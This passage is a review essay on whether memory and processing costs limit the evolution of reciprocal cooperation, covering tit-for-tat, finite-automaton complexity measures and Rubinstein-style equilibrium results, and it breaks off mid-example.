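# Memory and processing costs of reciprocity, and whether they limit the evolution of cooperation

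## Reciprocal cooperation and the argument that record-keeping limits it

Reciprocity is cooperation in which one individual helps another and later receives help in return. For example, a vampire bat that regurgitates blood for a hungry roost-mate gives up food now and benefits only if the favour is returned. Biologists and game theorists use reciprocity to explain why unrelated individuals help each other, given that natural selection should eliminate behaviour that lowers the helper's own survival or reproduction. In direct reciprocity, an individual decides whether to help a partner based on how that partner treated it before, while in indirect reciprocity it decides based on how the partner treated others.

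A helper has to choose whom to help, because cheats can exploit anyone who helps everybody. This requires stored information about the partner (a partner record) and a way to turn that record into a decision. People do this fairly easily for a few friends. Biologists have argued for decades about whether a fish or a monkey can do it, and whether the effort cancels out the benefits of reciprocity. Economists took up a similar question in the 1980s, when they began to measure how complicated a strategy is and to ask whether a player would bother to use it.

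### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and the payoffs are such that each does better by defecting while both would do better if both cooperated. Most work on reciprocity uses a simple version, the donation game, in which cooperating costs the actor c and gives the partner b, with b greater than c. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, measures both amounts in fitness, meaning reproductive success. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's payoffs are:

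| Player's own move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

A player scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does. If both players defect for this reason, each scores 0 instead of the 2 they would have scored if both had cooperated.

Repeating the game can change this, but not if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after the final round, so both defect in it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then cannot affect what happens in the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists therefore leave the number of rounds uncertain. After each round, the pair plays again with continuation probability δ, so the expected number of rounds is r = 1/(1−δ). A δ of 0.9 gives ten rounds on average.

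A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that picks a move after every possible history. A few of them turn up everywhere in this literature:

- AllC cooperates in every round and AllD defects in every round. Neither consults anything.
- Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.
- Generous tit-for-tat does the same, except that after a defection it still cooperates with some fixed probability q.
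- Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, and then defects for good.
- Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, cooperates first, then repeats its own last move if that move earned 3 or 2 and switches if it earned 0 or −1.

TFT became famous when it won a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He asked game theorists to submit programs and matched every program with every other for two hundred rounds a game.

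It is easy to see why TFT can hold off defectors. Take a population of TFT players and drop one AllD player into it. Two TFT players cooperate throughout and earn b − c per round, or (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total. The AllD player earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards, since its partner has stopped helping. TFT does better when

(b − c)/(1 − δ) > b, which rearranges to δ > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third, or an average of 1.5 rounds. At δ = 0.9, mutual cooperators expect 20 points each, while a defector gets 3. Grim trigger has the same threshold. Generous TFT gives a defector 3 points in the first round and an average of 3q in each of the nine expected rounds that follow, so at δ = 0.9 defection earns less than mutual cooperation as long as q is below 17/27, about 0.63. Win-stay, lose-shift needs longer relationships because it cooperates with AllD every other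 round, giving it 3 points each time. Its condition is δ > c/(b − c), which is one half here.

AllD also resists invasion, so reciprocity does not necessarily get started by itself. A lone TFT player among defectors earns −1 from each relationship, while the defectors earn 0 from one another. Under random pairing at δ = 0.9, TFT earns more than AllD once it makes up more than one eighteenth of the population.

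A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once common, it drives out any rare alternative. It is neutrally stable if no rare alternative can beat it, though some may do equally well and spread by random drift. If E(X,Y) is what X earns against Y, then S is evolutionarily stable when, for every alternative M, either E(S,S) > E(M,S), or E(S,S) = E(M,S) and E(S,M) > E(M,M). Neutral stability relaxes the last condition to E(S,M) ≥ E(M,M).

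TFT is only neutrally stable. In a population where everybody cooperates, TFT and AllC players behave identically and earn the same, so AllC can spread by chance. *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) uses this case to illustrate indirect invasion. AllD cannot invade a population of pure TFT, but it can invade once there are enough unconditional cooperators to exploit. With the payoffs above and δ = 0.9, an AllD player earns 30 from each AllC partner and 3 from each TFT partner, while the residents earn 20, so AllD can invade once AllC makes up more than about 63 percent of the population. The paper's general result is that every equilibrium of the repeated game can be invaded indirectly if the set of strategies is unrestricted. Populations therefore cycle between cooperation and defection instead of settling permanently on one strategy.

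Unlike AllC players, TFT players must keep records. If doing so lowers their payoff, AllC does better than TFT when everyone cooperates, instead of tying with it. Selection then reinforces the drift towards AllC, which leaves the population more vulnerable to defectors.

### How cognition entered the argument

Robert Trivers started the subject with *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), which asked when natural selection could favour a costly act towards a non-relative. His conditions were mostly ecological. The benefit to the recipient must exceed the cost to the donor, and individuals must have many occasions to help, meet the same few others repeatedly, and switch between donor and recipient often enough to even things out. Long lives and low dispersal make this likelier. The altruist must also be able to spot a cheat and stop helping it, which requires cognition. For humans,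 Trivers proposed that emotions such as gratitude, guilt and trust, more than careful record-keeping, steer people towards partners who repay. He also wondered whether the demands of human reciprocity had helped to drive the growth of the hominid brain. If so, a heavy cognitive load might favour the evolution of better cognition rather than limit cooperation.

Ten years later, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton joined Trivers's idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and to TFT. They stated that an organism needs no brain to play. Bacteria can respond to what their surroundings do to them, and that may be enough. But a defector must not be able to escape retaliation by hiding among anonymous others. Some animals can prevent this by recognising many individuals. Other organisms can rely on permanent contact with a single partner,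 as between a host and the organism living on it, or on a fixed meeting place. Trivers had already used the example of a cleaner fish that works at one spot on the reef. Stevens and Duque (2016), in *The psychology of reciprocal altruism*, point out that its clients need only remember the location and don't have to tell one cleaner from another.

The founding papers recognised that reciprocity requires information about partners and assumed that many species could easily meet this need. Optimism faded when field evidence did not accumulate. In *Why Is Reciprocity So Rare in Social Animals?* (2003), the theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein complained that three decades of research had produced only a modest number of animal examples, and he proposed eight theses to explain why.

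People often cite Hammerstein for the claim that animals are not clever enough to reciprocate, which is his eighth thesis. He objected to the common remark that tit-for-tat requires little cognition because the animal only has to remember the last round. In his view, this describes the simplicity of the model. A real animal that gets no help has to work out whether its partner refused, was unable to help, or did something that does not count as a move in the game. He called this the attribution problem, and thought that the processing behind it "may be costly and error prone".

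Most of the other theses have little to do with memory. Repeated-game models bind two players together as if by "magic glue", whereas animals can usually leave. Hammerstein's favourite example is the black hamlet, a hermaphroditic fish that trades eggs for fertilisation at dusk. Each fish divides its eggs into parcels and takes turns with its partner to provide them one at a time. A cheat can therefore gain at most one parcel without reciprocating, and then has to find a new partner before the spawning period ends. If it loses more by searching than it gains from the parcel, cheating brings no benefit and neither fish needs a long record of past exchanges. Hammerstein concluded that models which ignore partner markets may have overestimated the need for mental bookkeeping. Although many authors cite the paper for cognitive limits, this argument weakens the inference from the rarity of reciprocity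 to such limits, because if reciprocity is rare because animals can leave, it could be just as rare among animals with perfect memories.

The psychologists Jeffrey Stevens and Marc Hauser made the cognitive case much more directly in *Why be nice?* (2004), arguing that reciprocity is "too cognitively demanding for most, if not all, non-human animals". They discussed the abilities it seems to require, including memory and counting. Memories fade over time, other mentally demanding events interfere with them, and each additional partner adds more debts and favours to track. Laboratory animals distinguish quantities exactly only up to about four. A rat that has to press a key 24 times for food will press between 20 and 30 times, and an animal that imprecise will find it hard to notice when a partner returns slightly less than it received.

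Psychologists often describe the present value V of a reward of size A after a delay D by the formula V = A/(1 + kD), where a larger k means steeper discounting. Stevens and Hauser collected estimates of k of 0.67 per second for pigeons, 0.17 per second for rats and 0.014 per month for humans. By this formula, a favour in the donation game that costs 1 now and is certain to bring back 3 later is worthwhile only if the return comes within about three seconds for a pigeon, twelve seconds for a rat and twelve years for a person. The comparison is loose, since the animals were choosing food and the people money. Stevens and Hauser also note that discounting changes with context. For example, jays that take immediate rewards in the laboratory store acorns in autumn. But if steep discounting is the obstacle, better record-keeping would not help, because an animal that remembered every favour perfectly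 would still refuse to wait.

Researchers disagree about how rare reciprocity is. Carter (2014), in *The reciprocity controversy*, found that most reviews by then judged it absent or very rare outside humans, and attributed part of the disagreement to confusion over what the word means. Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, observed that researchers who assume reciprocity is cognitively demanding conclude that animals hardly ever show it, while those who assume the demands vary find it in many species. Some researchers reserve the term for animals that compute costs and benefits, a definition that almost guarantees reciprocity will be rare. Schweinfurth and Call reply that Trivers never required such calculation and that humans seldom do it either.

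### The argument in premises

Stripped of the particular species, the case for a cognitive limit goes roughly like this:

1. Reciprocity needs a record of what each partner did.
2. Keeping and using such records is costly, limited or prone to error, and more so as the number of partners grows.
3. This burden removes the advantage that reciprocators would otherwise have.
4. Therefore cognition limits the evolution of reciprocal cooperation.

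Premise 1 is true of TFT in a mixed population, but the hamlets and the cleaner fish show how little record-keeping reciprocity can require, and a creature with a single lifelong partner doesn't need to tell partners apart. Premise 2 is hard to deny in some form, since every nervous system uses energy and makes errors. The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which is a claim about the size of the burden. A real burden can still be far too small to matter when cooperation earns 20 and defection 3. Neither Hammerstein nor Stevens and Hauser expressed the burden on the same scale as b and c, so their papers give reasons to suspect a limit but don't show that one exists.

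García and van Veelen raise a different doubt about the conclusion. If populations can leave every equilibrium, cooperation will come and go however sophisticated the players are, and they argue that cognition may have only a limited effect on these cycles. They think the way new strategies arise, through mutation or some other process, matters more. A defender of the argument can accept this and still hold that record-keeping shortens the periods of cooperation, which is a weaker claim than "cognition prevents reciprocity" and probably easier to defend.

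Premise 2 also runs together three burdens that need not act alike: a price, a ceiling and an error rate.

A complexity penalty is an amount subtracted from a player's payoff for running a more complex strategy, such as the energy that extra brain tissue burns. It applies even when every partner cooperates and the record never affects a decision. At δ = 0.9, TFT could bear a penalty of up to 17 points per relationship and still beat a rare AllD player. But TFT and AllC earn the same before the penalty, so any penalty puts TFT behind, and AllC can then spread by selection instead of relying on chance. Even a small penalty may therefore seriously undermine reciprocity, an effect that comparing reciprocators only with defectors would miss.

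A memory limit has no effect until the player reaches it. An animal that can hold five partner records and has four partners does as well as one with unlimited memory. With twenty partners, it meets most of them as strangers, so the outcome depends on how it treats strangers. TFT opens by cooperating, so a TFT player with no records behaves as AllC. Memory limits can also help cooperation. In a game of known, fixed length, the argument for defecting throughout depends on players counting up to the last round. García and van Veelen note that if strategies are machines with too few internal states to count that far, cooperation can survive as an equilibrium.

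The effect of a memory error depends on which mistake the player makes. If a TFT player sometimes loses a record and then cooperates, as it would with a newcomer, it is in effect playing generous TFT, with q equal to the chance of forgetting. By the sum given earlier, it can forget a partner's last move more than half the time and still do better than a rare defector. If it instead remembers a cooperative partner as a defector, it defects, and the partner copies that defection in the next round. Two TFT players then alternate in retaliating, each averaging 1 point a round instead of 2, until another mistake happens to end it. Generous TFT returns to cooperation sooner because it sometimes cooperates after a defection, which requires no better memory.

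## What a reciprocator must store and compute

TFT is easy to describe, but a player who uses it among several partners has quite a lot to do at each meeting. Suppose a hungry bat approaches a roost-mate that plays TFT. The roost-mate has to:

1. Recognise the other bat, by comparing it with the bats it already knows.
2. Retrieve the record of what that bat did last time.
3. Judge whether that act was cooperative.
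4. Choose. It feeds the bat if the last act was cooperative or if it has no record, and otherwise refuses.
5. Update the record once the other bat has had its own chance to help.

Retrieving and updating are memory tasks, while judging and choosing are processing tasks. Recognition needs both, since the bat must store a likeness of each partner and compare it with the animal in front of it. A bat may judge an act as it happens and store only the judgement, or it may store what happened and judge later. Storing what happened takes more memory but lets the bat revise its judgement, for instance if it learns that the partner had found no food that night. Judging may well be the hardest step for a real animal, because of the attribution problem that Hammerstein described. Most game-theoretic models leave out both recognition and judgement, since the player knows for certain who the partner is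 and whether it cooperated.

### Memory length and machine states

Theorists measure a strategy's complexity mainly by its memory length or number of states, and the two measures can give very different results.

*Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Gaffney, Harper and Knight, 2019) defines a player's memory length as the smallest n for which the player could forget everything except the last n rounds and still play exactly the same way. Memory length is 0 for AllC and AllD, 1 for TFT, and 2 for tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row.

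Each player either cooperates or defects, so a round has four possible outcomes and the last n rounds have 4^n possible histories. A memory-n strategy is a table with one entry for each history, giving the probability of cooperating next. If every entry is 0 or 1, the strategy is deterministic. There are 2^(4^n) deterministic strategies, which is 16 for memory-1, 65,536 for memory-2 and about 1.8 × 10^19 for memory-3. Nowak (2026) explored the deterministic memory-1 and memory-2 strategies by simulation in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*.

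These large numbers of rules make searching through them hard for a researcher or an evolving population, but each player runs only one rule. A memory-2 player needs to store four bits about each partner (two moves from each of two rounds) and one 16-entry table that it can use with every partner. As n increases, the record for each partner grows linearly and the table grows exponentially.

Strategies with the same memory length may also need different inputs. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, distinguish reactive rules such as TFT, which use only the partner's last move, from rules such as win-stay, lose-shift, which also use the player's own last move. They call the reactive rules "memory-1/2".

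The other measure treats a strategy as a finite automaton. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* defines an automaton by a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule for which move to make in each state, and a rule for choosing the next state based on the current one and the other player's move. Ariel Rubinstein drew several such machines in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986). His TFT machine has one state for cooperating and one for defecting, and the partner's move determines which comes next. A strategy that answers a defection with three rounds of punishment and then returns to cooperation needs at least four states, because the machine must track how many rounds of punishment remain.

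In *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, Kalai and Stanford (1988) defined the number of states a strategy needs without reference to machines. It is the number of different ways the strategy can continue, counted across every possible history of the game, and it equals the number of states in the smallest automaton that can play the strategy. After the partner cooperates, TFT continues exactly as it would at the start of a new game. After the partner defects, TFT defects once and then goes back to copying. It has no third way to continue, however long the game has lasted, so it needs two states.

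| Strategy | Memory length | States |
|---|---|---|
| AllC or AllD | 0 | 1 |
| TFT | 1 | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 2 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 2 | 3 |
| Three rounds of punishment | 3 | 4 |

Win-stay, lose-shift uses more information than TFT but needs no more states, because a machine's state already determines its own move. For the same reason, two states are enough for any of the 16 deterministic memory-1 rules.

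The two columns rise together here, but they don't have to. Gaffney and colleagues describe a two-state machine that always cooperates in one state and copies its partner in the other, switching states whenever the partner cooperates. After a long run of mutual cooperation, you can't tell from the recent rounds which state it is in or how it would respond to a defection, so its memory length is infinite. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, describe a more practical case. Their players keep a running tally of how often the two players' actions have been consistent, and cooperate once it passes a threshold. The tally reflects the whole history, but the player stores no individual rounds. The number of states can also overstate the storage needed, since a tally with a thousand possible values needs a thousand states but only ten bits.

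The number of states also depends on whether moves are attached to the states or to the transitions between them. Rubinstein attaches them to states. Gaffney and colleagues attach them to transitions, so the machine takes in the partner's last move and answers it in one step. TFT then needs only one state, the same as AllC. The player still has to remember the partner's move until they next meet, but the move is counted as an input instead of as something stored. The choice matters in models that reduce a player's payoff for each state, because it determines whether the reduction is larger for TFT than for AllC.

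### Finding a good reply

Rubinstein considered only the burden of operating a rule, not that of working out which rule is best. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, studied how much computation it takes to find the machine that does best against the machines the other players use. For a fixed number of players, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which computer scientists regard as manageable. If the number of players can also grow, Gilboa found the problem "difficult".

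With one partner, the player only has to decide what to do in each of the partner's states. Suppose the partner plays TFT, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. Cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round, if there is one, so the expected net gain is 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 whatever state the partner is in. The best reply is therefore to cooperate every time, so a player who knows that its partner uses TFT can play AllC and remember nothing.

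A player who faces many opponents in the same game has to consider every combination of their states. Ten opponents with two states each give 1,024 combinations. But someone who plays tit-for-tat with ten partners is usually in ten separate two-player games, each of which is easy to solve.

More realistically, players can't see each other's machines. If the partner might be using any one of many machines, finding the best reply is hard even with two players, though it becomes manageable again when the number of possible machines has a known limit.

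*Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, by Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), proves that for a large class of strategies, a player gains nothing by remembering more than its partner does. If the partner responds only to the player's last n moves, the player has a best reply that depends only on those same n moves, since nothing else affects what the partner will do. This leaves 16 deterministic rules to check for n = 2 and 256 for n = 3. According to Nowak, *Should I Remember More Than You?* extends the result to any kind of record that a player can update round by round. In related work, Kalai and Stanford concluded that in almost all two-player games, if an equilibrium holds after every history and survives small changes in how much the players value the future, both players' strategies have the same number of states and the same memory length.

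All of this assumes that the player knows the partner's strategy. In a mixed population, a longer record might help the player distinguish a retaliating TFT player from an AllD player. A bat that has inherited TFT doesn't have to compute a best reply, because natural selection among strategies has in effect replaced that computation.

### Storage for 150 partners

If a single machine handles all N of a TFT player's partners, and they turn up in any order, each state has to specify a move for every partner who might appear next. Two histories that differ in even one partner's last move lead to different continuations, because the player will treat that partner differently at their next meeting. There are 2^N possible patterns of last moves, and by Kalai and Stanford's result the machine needs a state for each. That means 1,024 states for ten partners and about 1.4 × 10^45 for 150.

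Alternatively, the player can be described as keeping a separate record for each partner. TFT needs one bit per partner, so 150 partners take 150 bits, about as much as 19 letters of computer text. This is the same player as before, but the description counts the bits rather than their 2^150 possible combinations, which are the player's states. A penalty per state would be enormous for a player with many partners, while the same penalty per bit would hardly matter.

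Separate records are useful only if the player can match each one to its owner. To do that, the player has to recognise a face or a voice under changing conditions and then find the record that goes with it. The records themselves need little memory. Eight bits are enough to give each of 150 partners a different number, so these numbers and a one-bit record for each partner would take 1,350 bits in total. Even a full list of both players' moves over ten rounds with every partner would take only 3,000 bits, excluding the identifying numbers. This suggests that, with many partners, the main burden is matching and retrieval rather than the amount of stored information.

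This is only an inference from counting bits, and brains don't store facts the way computers do. If it is true, people should make more mistakes as the number of partners grows, even if they have to remember only one move from each. Baek and colleagues cite experiments in which people had trouble recalling their partners' decisions, especially with several partners or over several rounds. The difficulty with several partners fits the inference, but the difficulty over several rounds fits less well, since another round with the same partner adds something to remember without adding anyone new to recognise.

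Forgetting could also explain even the first result. With more partners, a player usually waits longer and has more intervening meetings before seeing the same one again, so records may fade or interfere with each other. A better experiment would keep the delay and the number of intervening meetings the same, and vary only how easy the partners are to tell apart. Given the arithmetic, the amount of information is unlikely to be what stops reciprocity, but we can't yet tell from the evidence whether the problem is poor matching or forgetting.

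Even if matching turns out to be the main burden, it may not be much of an obstacle to reciprocity, because many animals already have to recognise their mates, offspring or rivals. To reciprocate, they only have to remember one more fact about an individual they already know. If a species evolved individual recognition only in order to reciprocate, the benefits of cooperation would have to make up for all the memory and processing that recognition requires.

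### Remembering payoffs

Players who learn strategies by imitating others need another kind of memory, because they must have some idea of who is doing well. Biological evolution doesn't require this, since successful individuals leave more offspring whether or not anyone knows which strategy is best. Models of imitation usually assume that players compare average payoffs over all rounds and all partners. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, call it a "curious inconsistency" that these players remember every payoff when they choose a strategy but only one round when they choose a move.

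They simulated a population of 100 playing the donation game with reactive strategies. Each strategy consists of a probability of cooperating in the first round, a probability p of cooperating after the partner cooperates, and a probability q of cooperating after it defects. From time to time, a learner compares its own payoff π_L with the payoff π_R of a randomly chosen role model. It then copies the role model's strategy with probability

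1/(1 + e^(−β(π_R − π_L))),

where a larger β makes the learner more sensitive to the difference. Occasionally a learner tries a random strategy instead. In one version of the model, the payoffs are averages over all games. In the other, each is what the player earned in the very last round of its last game.

Using only the last payoff changes how forgiving a population can be without being invaded by defectors. In a large population of generous TFT players, the players cooperate with each other and earn b − c every round. A single AllD player added to this population receives b in the last round of a game if its partner cooperates then, which happens with probability 1 − δ + δq. The last round is also the first with probability 1 − δ, and generous TFT always cooperates in the first round. In any later round, it cooperates with the AllD player with probability q.

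If learners compare averages, the usual limit for generous TFT against a rare defector applies:

q < 1 − c/(δb).

If they compare last payoffs and β is very large, they copy whichever player earned more in that one round. The defector earned either b, which beats b − c, or 0, which doesn't. Cooperation is stable if the defector comes out ahead less than half the time, which requires

q < 1 − 1/(2δ).

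In long games, where δ is close to 1, the two limits become 1 − c/b and 1/2. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the first is again about 0.63 and the second is about 0.44. Increasing b to 10 raises the first to 0.89 but does not change the second, because a learner who sees one round notices only that the defector did better, not how often that happens. Strict TFT (q = 0) now needs δ above one half, or more than two rounds on average, instead of δ > c/b. When b is less than 2c, however, the second limit is higher than the first, so a short payoff memory allows more forgiveness.

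In the simulations, players who compared average payoffs cooperated 52 percent of the time at b/c = 3 and 98 percent at b/c = 10. Players who used only their last payoff cooperated 37 and 51 percent of the time. At b/c = 10, defectors resisted an average of 798 new strategies before one replaced them when learners used their last payoff, compared with 159 when learners used averages. The gap disappeared when β was very small, because one unusual round does little to mislead players who barely respond to payoffs.

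Remembering a second payoff makes a large difference. Suppose learners add up their last two payoffs, b is more than 2c, and games are long. Cooperators have earned 2(b − c), which is more than b, so a defector looks better only if it received b both times. This happens with probability q², so cooperation is stable as long as q² < 1/2, which means q must be below about 0.71. The limit is the same whether the two payoffs come from two rounds with one partner or from one round with each of two partners. In the simulations, both arrangements brought cooperation close to the level reached with complete averages, and Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that a record of two or three past outcomes is enough. If learners remember their average payoff from a whole game with one partner, the limit on q returns to 1 − c/b.

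The model still makes learning easier than it really is, because learners see the role model's payoff and can copy its strategy exactly. A real observer sees only what someone did and has to guess the rule behind it. Glynatsi and colleagues note that this would be particularly difficult for someone with a poor memory.

Nowak's simulations also suggest that learners don't need to sample many partners. Each player chose one partner per generation, could also be chosen by others, and compared the payoffs from those games. In populations of 1,000 with frequent mutation, cooperation remained high even when its cost was 99.7 percent of the benefit, and increasing the number of chosen partners from one to 100 had no discernible effect. But each payoff was a long-run average over a whole repeated game, so these players had much better information than someone who remembers a single round.

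## Rational players whose memory is costly or limited

In the simplest economic models of limited memory, two players who understand the game perfectly each choose a finite automaton to play it for them. A pair of automata is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing only their own. Only the automaton's states are costly or limited.

### Why tit-for-tat loses its punishment state

In Rubinstein's model, each player uses an automaton and loses a small amount of payoff each round for every state it keeps, whether or not the automaton ever enters that state. He studied the limiting case in which this loss is so small that it only breaks ties, so a player wants the highest average payoff per round over an endless game and, among automata that earn the same, prefers the one with the fewest states. His payoffs match the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

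Suppose both players use TFT:

1. Both automata start in their cooperating state. Neither sees a defection, so both stay there, and each player averages 2.
2. Neither automaton ever enters its defecting state. If one player deletes that state, what remains is AllC, which makes the same moves against TFT and still averages 2.
3. AllC has one state and TFT has two, so the player prefers AllC. Two TFT players are therefore not in equilibrium.
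4. The other player now faces AllC. It can average 3 instead of 2 by switching to AllD, which also has only one state.
5. The AllC player now averages −1 and switches to AllD too. Both players average 0, and neither can improve on that with any automaton.

The same reasoning applies to any strategy. If an automaton never enters a certain state against a given partner, its owner can delete that state without changing any move. Any fee above zero is enough to make the deletion worthwhile, so no automaton in an equilibrium has an unused state. Grim trigger loses its punishment state in this way, because a player never has to carry out a threat that works. Rubinstein compared this to institutions and human abilities that degenerate when people don't use them regularly. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) applies the same rule to relationships that may end after any round.

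For TFT, the argument depends on how one counts states. Gaffney and colleagues count them in a way that gives TFT no more states than AllC, so a TFT player doesn't reduce the number of states by switching to AllC, and two TFT players are in equilibrium after all. A grim trigger player could still drop a state. Rubinstein called his own measure naive and suggested that others might include the complexity of the transitions between states. Under such a measure, TFT would probably be more complex than AllC again, because only TFT responds to its partner.

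### Cooperation that starts with a defection

Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, kept the preference for smaller automata and found that cooperation can survive it, though not through TFT. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, gives an example with two states, Showoff and Cooperative:

- In Showoff, the automaton defects. It moves to Cooperative if the partner also defects, and otherwise stays in Showoff.
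- In Cooperative, it cooperates. It returns to Showoff if the partner defects, and otherwise stays in Cooperative.

The automaton starts in Showoff. Two players who use it defect once and then always cooperate, so each averages 2, and no other automaton earns more against it. Neither player can switch to an automaton with fewer states without earning less. AllC would average −1, because its partner would stay in Showoff forever, and AllD would average 1.5, because it would earn 0 and 3 in alternate rounds.

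This automaton is win-stay, lose-shift, except that it defects on the first move. The usual version starts by cooperating, so it never enters its defecting state against a copy of itself, and a player for whom states are costly would delete that state. If both players start by defecting, they need the state for the first round.

At δ = 0.9, two Showoff players expect 18 points each, 2 fewer than if they had cooperated from the start. AllD expects about 14.2 against Showoff, so Showoff's second state is worth keeping as long as the deduction for it is less than about 3.8 points per relationship.

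All of this assumes that players choose their automata once, before the first round. Rubinstein's 1986 model also requires an automaton to remain the best choice at every later round. After round one, a Showoff player no longer needs its Showoff state and would delete it, leaving the partner free to defect. An automaton can therefore contain only states that it keeps returning to, and Rubinstein proved that this rules out lasting mutual cooperation.

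The players' only alternative to mutual defection is to take turns defecting. In Rubinstein's example, each automaton has a state called Take, in which it defects, and a state called Give, in which it cooperates. One player starts in Take and the other in Give, and they swap every round, so each averages a payoff of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If its partner fails to cooperate when it should, a player stays in Take until the partner does. This threat requires no extra state, because the player already needs Take for its own turns to defect.

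Which model is more realistic depends on what a player can discard partway through a relationship. An animal can't shed brain tissue between meetings, which fits the version where players choose once. A skill that fades without practice is closer to the 1986 model.

### Which payoffs remain

When states are free, the players can sustain almost any division of the gains from cooperation. They agree on a repeating pattern of moves, and each threatens to defect for ever if the other departs from it. This result, called the folk theorem, covers every pair of average payoffs that some pattern can produce and that gives each player at least 0, the amount a player can always secure by defecting. On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, these pairs fill a four-sided area with corners at (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3). The tie-breaking fee reduces this area to two lines.

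| Model | Average payoffs possible in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| States are free | The whole four-sided area |
| Tie-breaking fee, automata chosen once | The line from (0, 0) to (2, 2) and the line from (2, 0) to (0, 2) |
| Tie-breaking fee, automata must stay optimal in every round | The point (0, 0) and the line between (2, 0) and (0, 2), without its ends |

On the line from (2, 0) to (0, 2), the players together earn 2 points per round, half of what they would earn from mutual cooperation.

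Only lines remain because players can save states by using their partner's moves to keep track of time. Two finite automata that play each other long enough must eventually repeat a cycle of moves. Suppose a player cooperates in two successive rounds of this cycle, while its partner cooperates in one and defects in the other. If the player has a separate state for each round, it uses them only to keep its place in the cycle. Because the partner's move already differs between the two rounds, the player could use one state for both and let that move determine when to leave it. The player would therefore switch to the smaller automaton.

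In equilibrium, whenever one player repeats a move within the cycle, the other must do so too. A cycle can therefore combine mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or consist of rounds in which exactly one player cooperates, but it can't mix these two types. Full cooperation, at (2, 2), is still an equilibrium outcome. The fee eliminates TFT and many unequal divisions of the gains, but reciprocators who can commit to an automaton at the start lose very little.

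### When players cannot be sure which automaton they face

*Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2010) restores the missing divisions by changing two assumptions. First, a player's payoff is its long-run average minus k for each state in its automaton. Second, players can use mixed strategies, so each draws its automaton at random from a set, and its partner knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw. As k approaches zero, every pair of payoffs in the four-sided area that gives both players more than 0 becomes possible in equilibrium, and the total deduction for states also approaches zero.

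According to Hernández and Solan's 2014 revision of the same paper, the price would have no effect without the mixing. A player who knows the partner's automaton never needs more states than that automaton has, so the player has no reason to buy a bigger one, with or without a price. When the player is uncertain about the partner's automaton, extra states become useful for finding out which one it is.

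Suppose, for example, that in a cycle of six rounds both players defect in one, both cooperate in two, and Player 1 cooperates while Player 2 defects in the other three. Player 1 averages 1/6 and Player 2 averages 13/6, a pair of payoffs that is on neither line. Player 1 can save states by reusing some from earlier in the game, but a reused state has to accept both cooperation and defection from the partner. If Player 2 knew which states these were, it could defect without punishment while Player 1 was in them, even when it was supposed to cooperate. Player 1 therefore chooses their positions at random.

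The players start with n³ rounds of mutual defection, where n is large. They then alternate between blocks of mutual cooperation and blocks of mutual defection for roughly 2n² rounds before beginning the six-round cycle. Hernández and Solan compare this to two strangers who meet, exchange threats, make small talk and finally get down to business. The reused states are hidden in the alternating blocks. If Player 2 defects in the wrong place, Player 1's automaton restarts with another n³ rounds of mutual defection.

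Player 2 needs about n³ states to play as agreed. To search for the reused states, it needs another n³ for each restart, and the number of places to try is proportional to n, so a full search takes on the order of n⁴ states. The payoff deducted per state, k, must be large enough to make the search unprofitable but small enough that the agreed automaton is still worth using. In the construction, k must therefore lie between 12/n⁴ and η/(4n³), where η is less than either player's average payoff in the cycle. Without the deduction, Player 2 would use the larger automaton and find the reused states.

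Rubinstein and Abreu avoided mixed strategies because randomising is a complex operation. Hernández and Solan reply that whoever chooses the automaton may be more capable than whoever plays it, as when a firm trains its sales staff. Alternatively, each possible partner may use a fixed automaton, but the player doesn't know which partner it will meet. The uncertainty then comes from variety in the population, so no individual has to randomise.

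Hernández and Solan call the automata "outrageously large". In the example above, η is below 1/6, so a suitable price exists only if n is greater than 288. The players would then begin with more than 24 million rounds of mutual defection. A long-run average ignores any finite opening, but a pair that expects to meet ten times would never reach the cooperative part. The theorem shows that unequal divisions are possible in principle even when memory has a small price. It adds little to the case for reciprocity, since two Showoff players already achieve full cooperation with two states each.

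### A limit on states when the last round is known

A limit on memory can help cooperation in a game of known length, where players with unlimited memory would defect from the first round. In a 100-round example, a player earns 5 each round for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Two tit-for-tat (TFT) players earn 300 each. A player who cooperates with TFT for 99 rounds and defects in the last earns 99 × 3 + 5 = 302.

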